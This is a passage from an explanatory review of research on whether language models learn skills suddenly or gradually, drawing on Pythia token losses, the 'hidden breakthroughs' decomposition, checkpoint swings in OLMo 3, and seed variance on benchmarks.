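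Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but more often it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They also acknowledge that treating learning as gradual may be simpler, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one seed per size.

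Later work has kept the basic idea but changed its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive a scaling law for models trained repeatedly on the same limited text.

Benchmark averages can similarly hide differences in which questions models get right. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size had similar accuracy on common multiple-choice tests whatever their seed, apart from two unusual runs out of 50. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

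### Hidden breakthroughs in training loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. They divide the loss by example and also by direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to the model's weights. The contribution of one direction to the change in loss on one example is roughly

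(slope of the loss along that direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose contributions change at similar times.

They tested this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that required carrying a 1. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, that share rose to 97%. This is a plausible counterpart to GPT-3's missed carries, since a model seems to learn carrying separately from adding digits.

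In 35.5% of the groups, the main change came after the average loss had leveled off, compared with none when the researchers grouped tokens by ordinary loss. They found similar late changes in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, including one in predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The method marks the moment when each curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, even if it accelerates only slightly, so these percentages do not measure how sudden the changes were. Gains along one direction can also offset losses along another, so a breakthrough in one component may not change the model's answers. Kangaslahti and colleagues also say that applying the method to large models would require calculations that use less compute and probably less frequent checkpoints.

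### Larger models and reasoning benchmarks

Sudden changes also occur in much larger models, though not always as new abilities. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on prompts that tempt a model to copy a pattern. In one prompt, the answers to the solved arithmetic problems run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next problem breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred when the model had to predict the output of short programs.

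The swings remained when Wen and colleagues subtracted the probability of the tempting answer from that of the correct one. This score is continuous, but it still changes sharply when the two answers are about equally likely. If they are the only candidates and the correct one goes from 20 times less likely than the other to 20 times more likely, the score moves from −0.9 to 0.9. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would be a better test.

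The model could evidently do the arithmetic before and after its score fell to zero, so the swings probably reflect competition between two ways of answering. Hu and colleagues proposed a similar competition to explain accelerated emergence. On ten common test sets, including maths word problems, performance was stable throughout training.

The swings may still affect later reasoning. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their prompts and a later one that did badly, then gave both the same maths training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first scored 36.3% and the second 29.8%.

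Differences between seeds may matter less in large models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But predictions converged more for common words than for rare ones, and solving a reasoning problem may depend on a few rare and difficult tokens.

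None of these studies trains many seeds of a model that can write useful programs or solve multi-step maths problems, so their results show only what might happen on code and reasoning benchmarks. Under the quantization model, a benchmark score should rise gradually if its problems depend on many skills that models learn at different sizes, and suddenly if they depend on one skill or on several learned at about the same size. A smooth curve is therefore more likely on HumanEval, whose problems vary, than on DELTA's HAS puzzles, which all need much the same program. To tell sudden from gradual learning in either case, researchers would need the log pass rate on each problem, from closely spaced checkpoints and several seeds.
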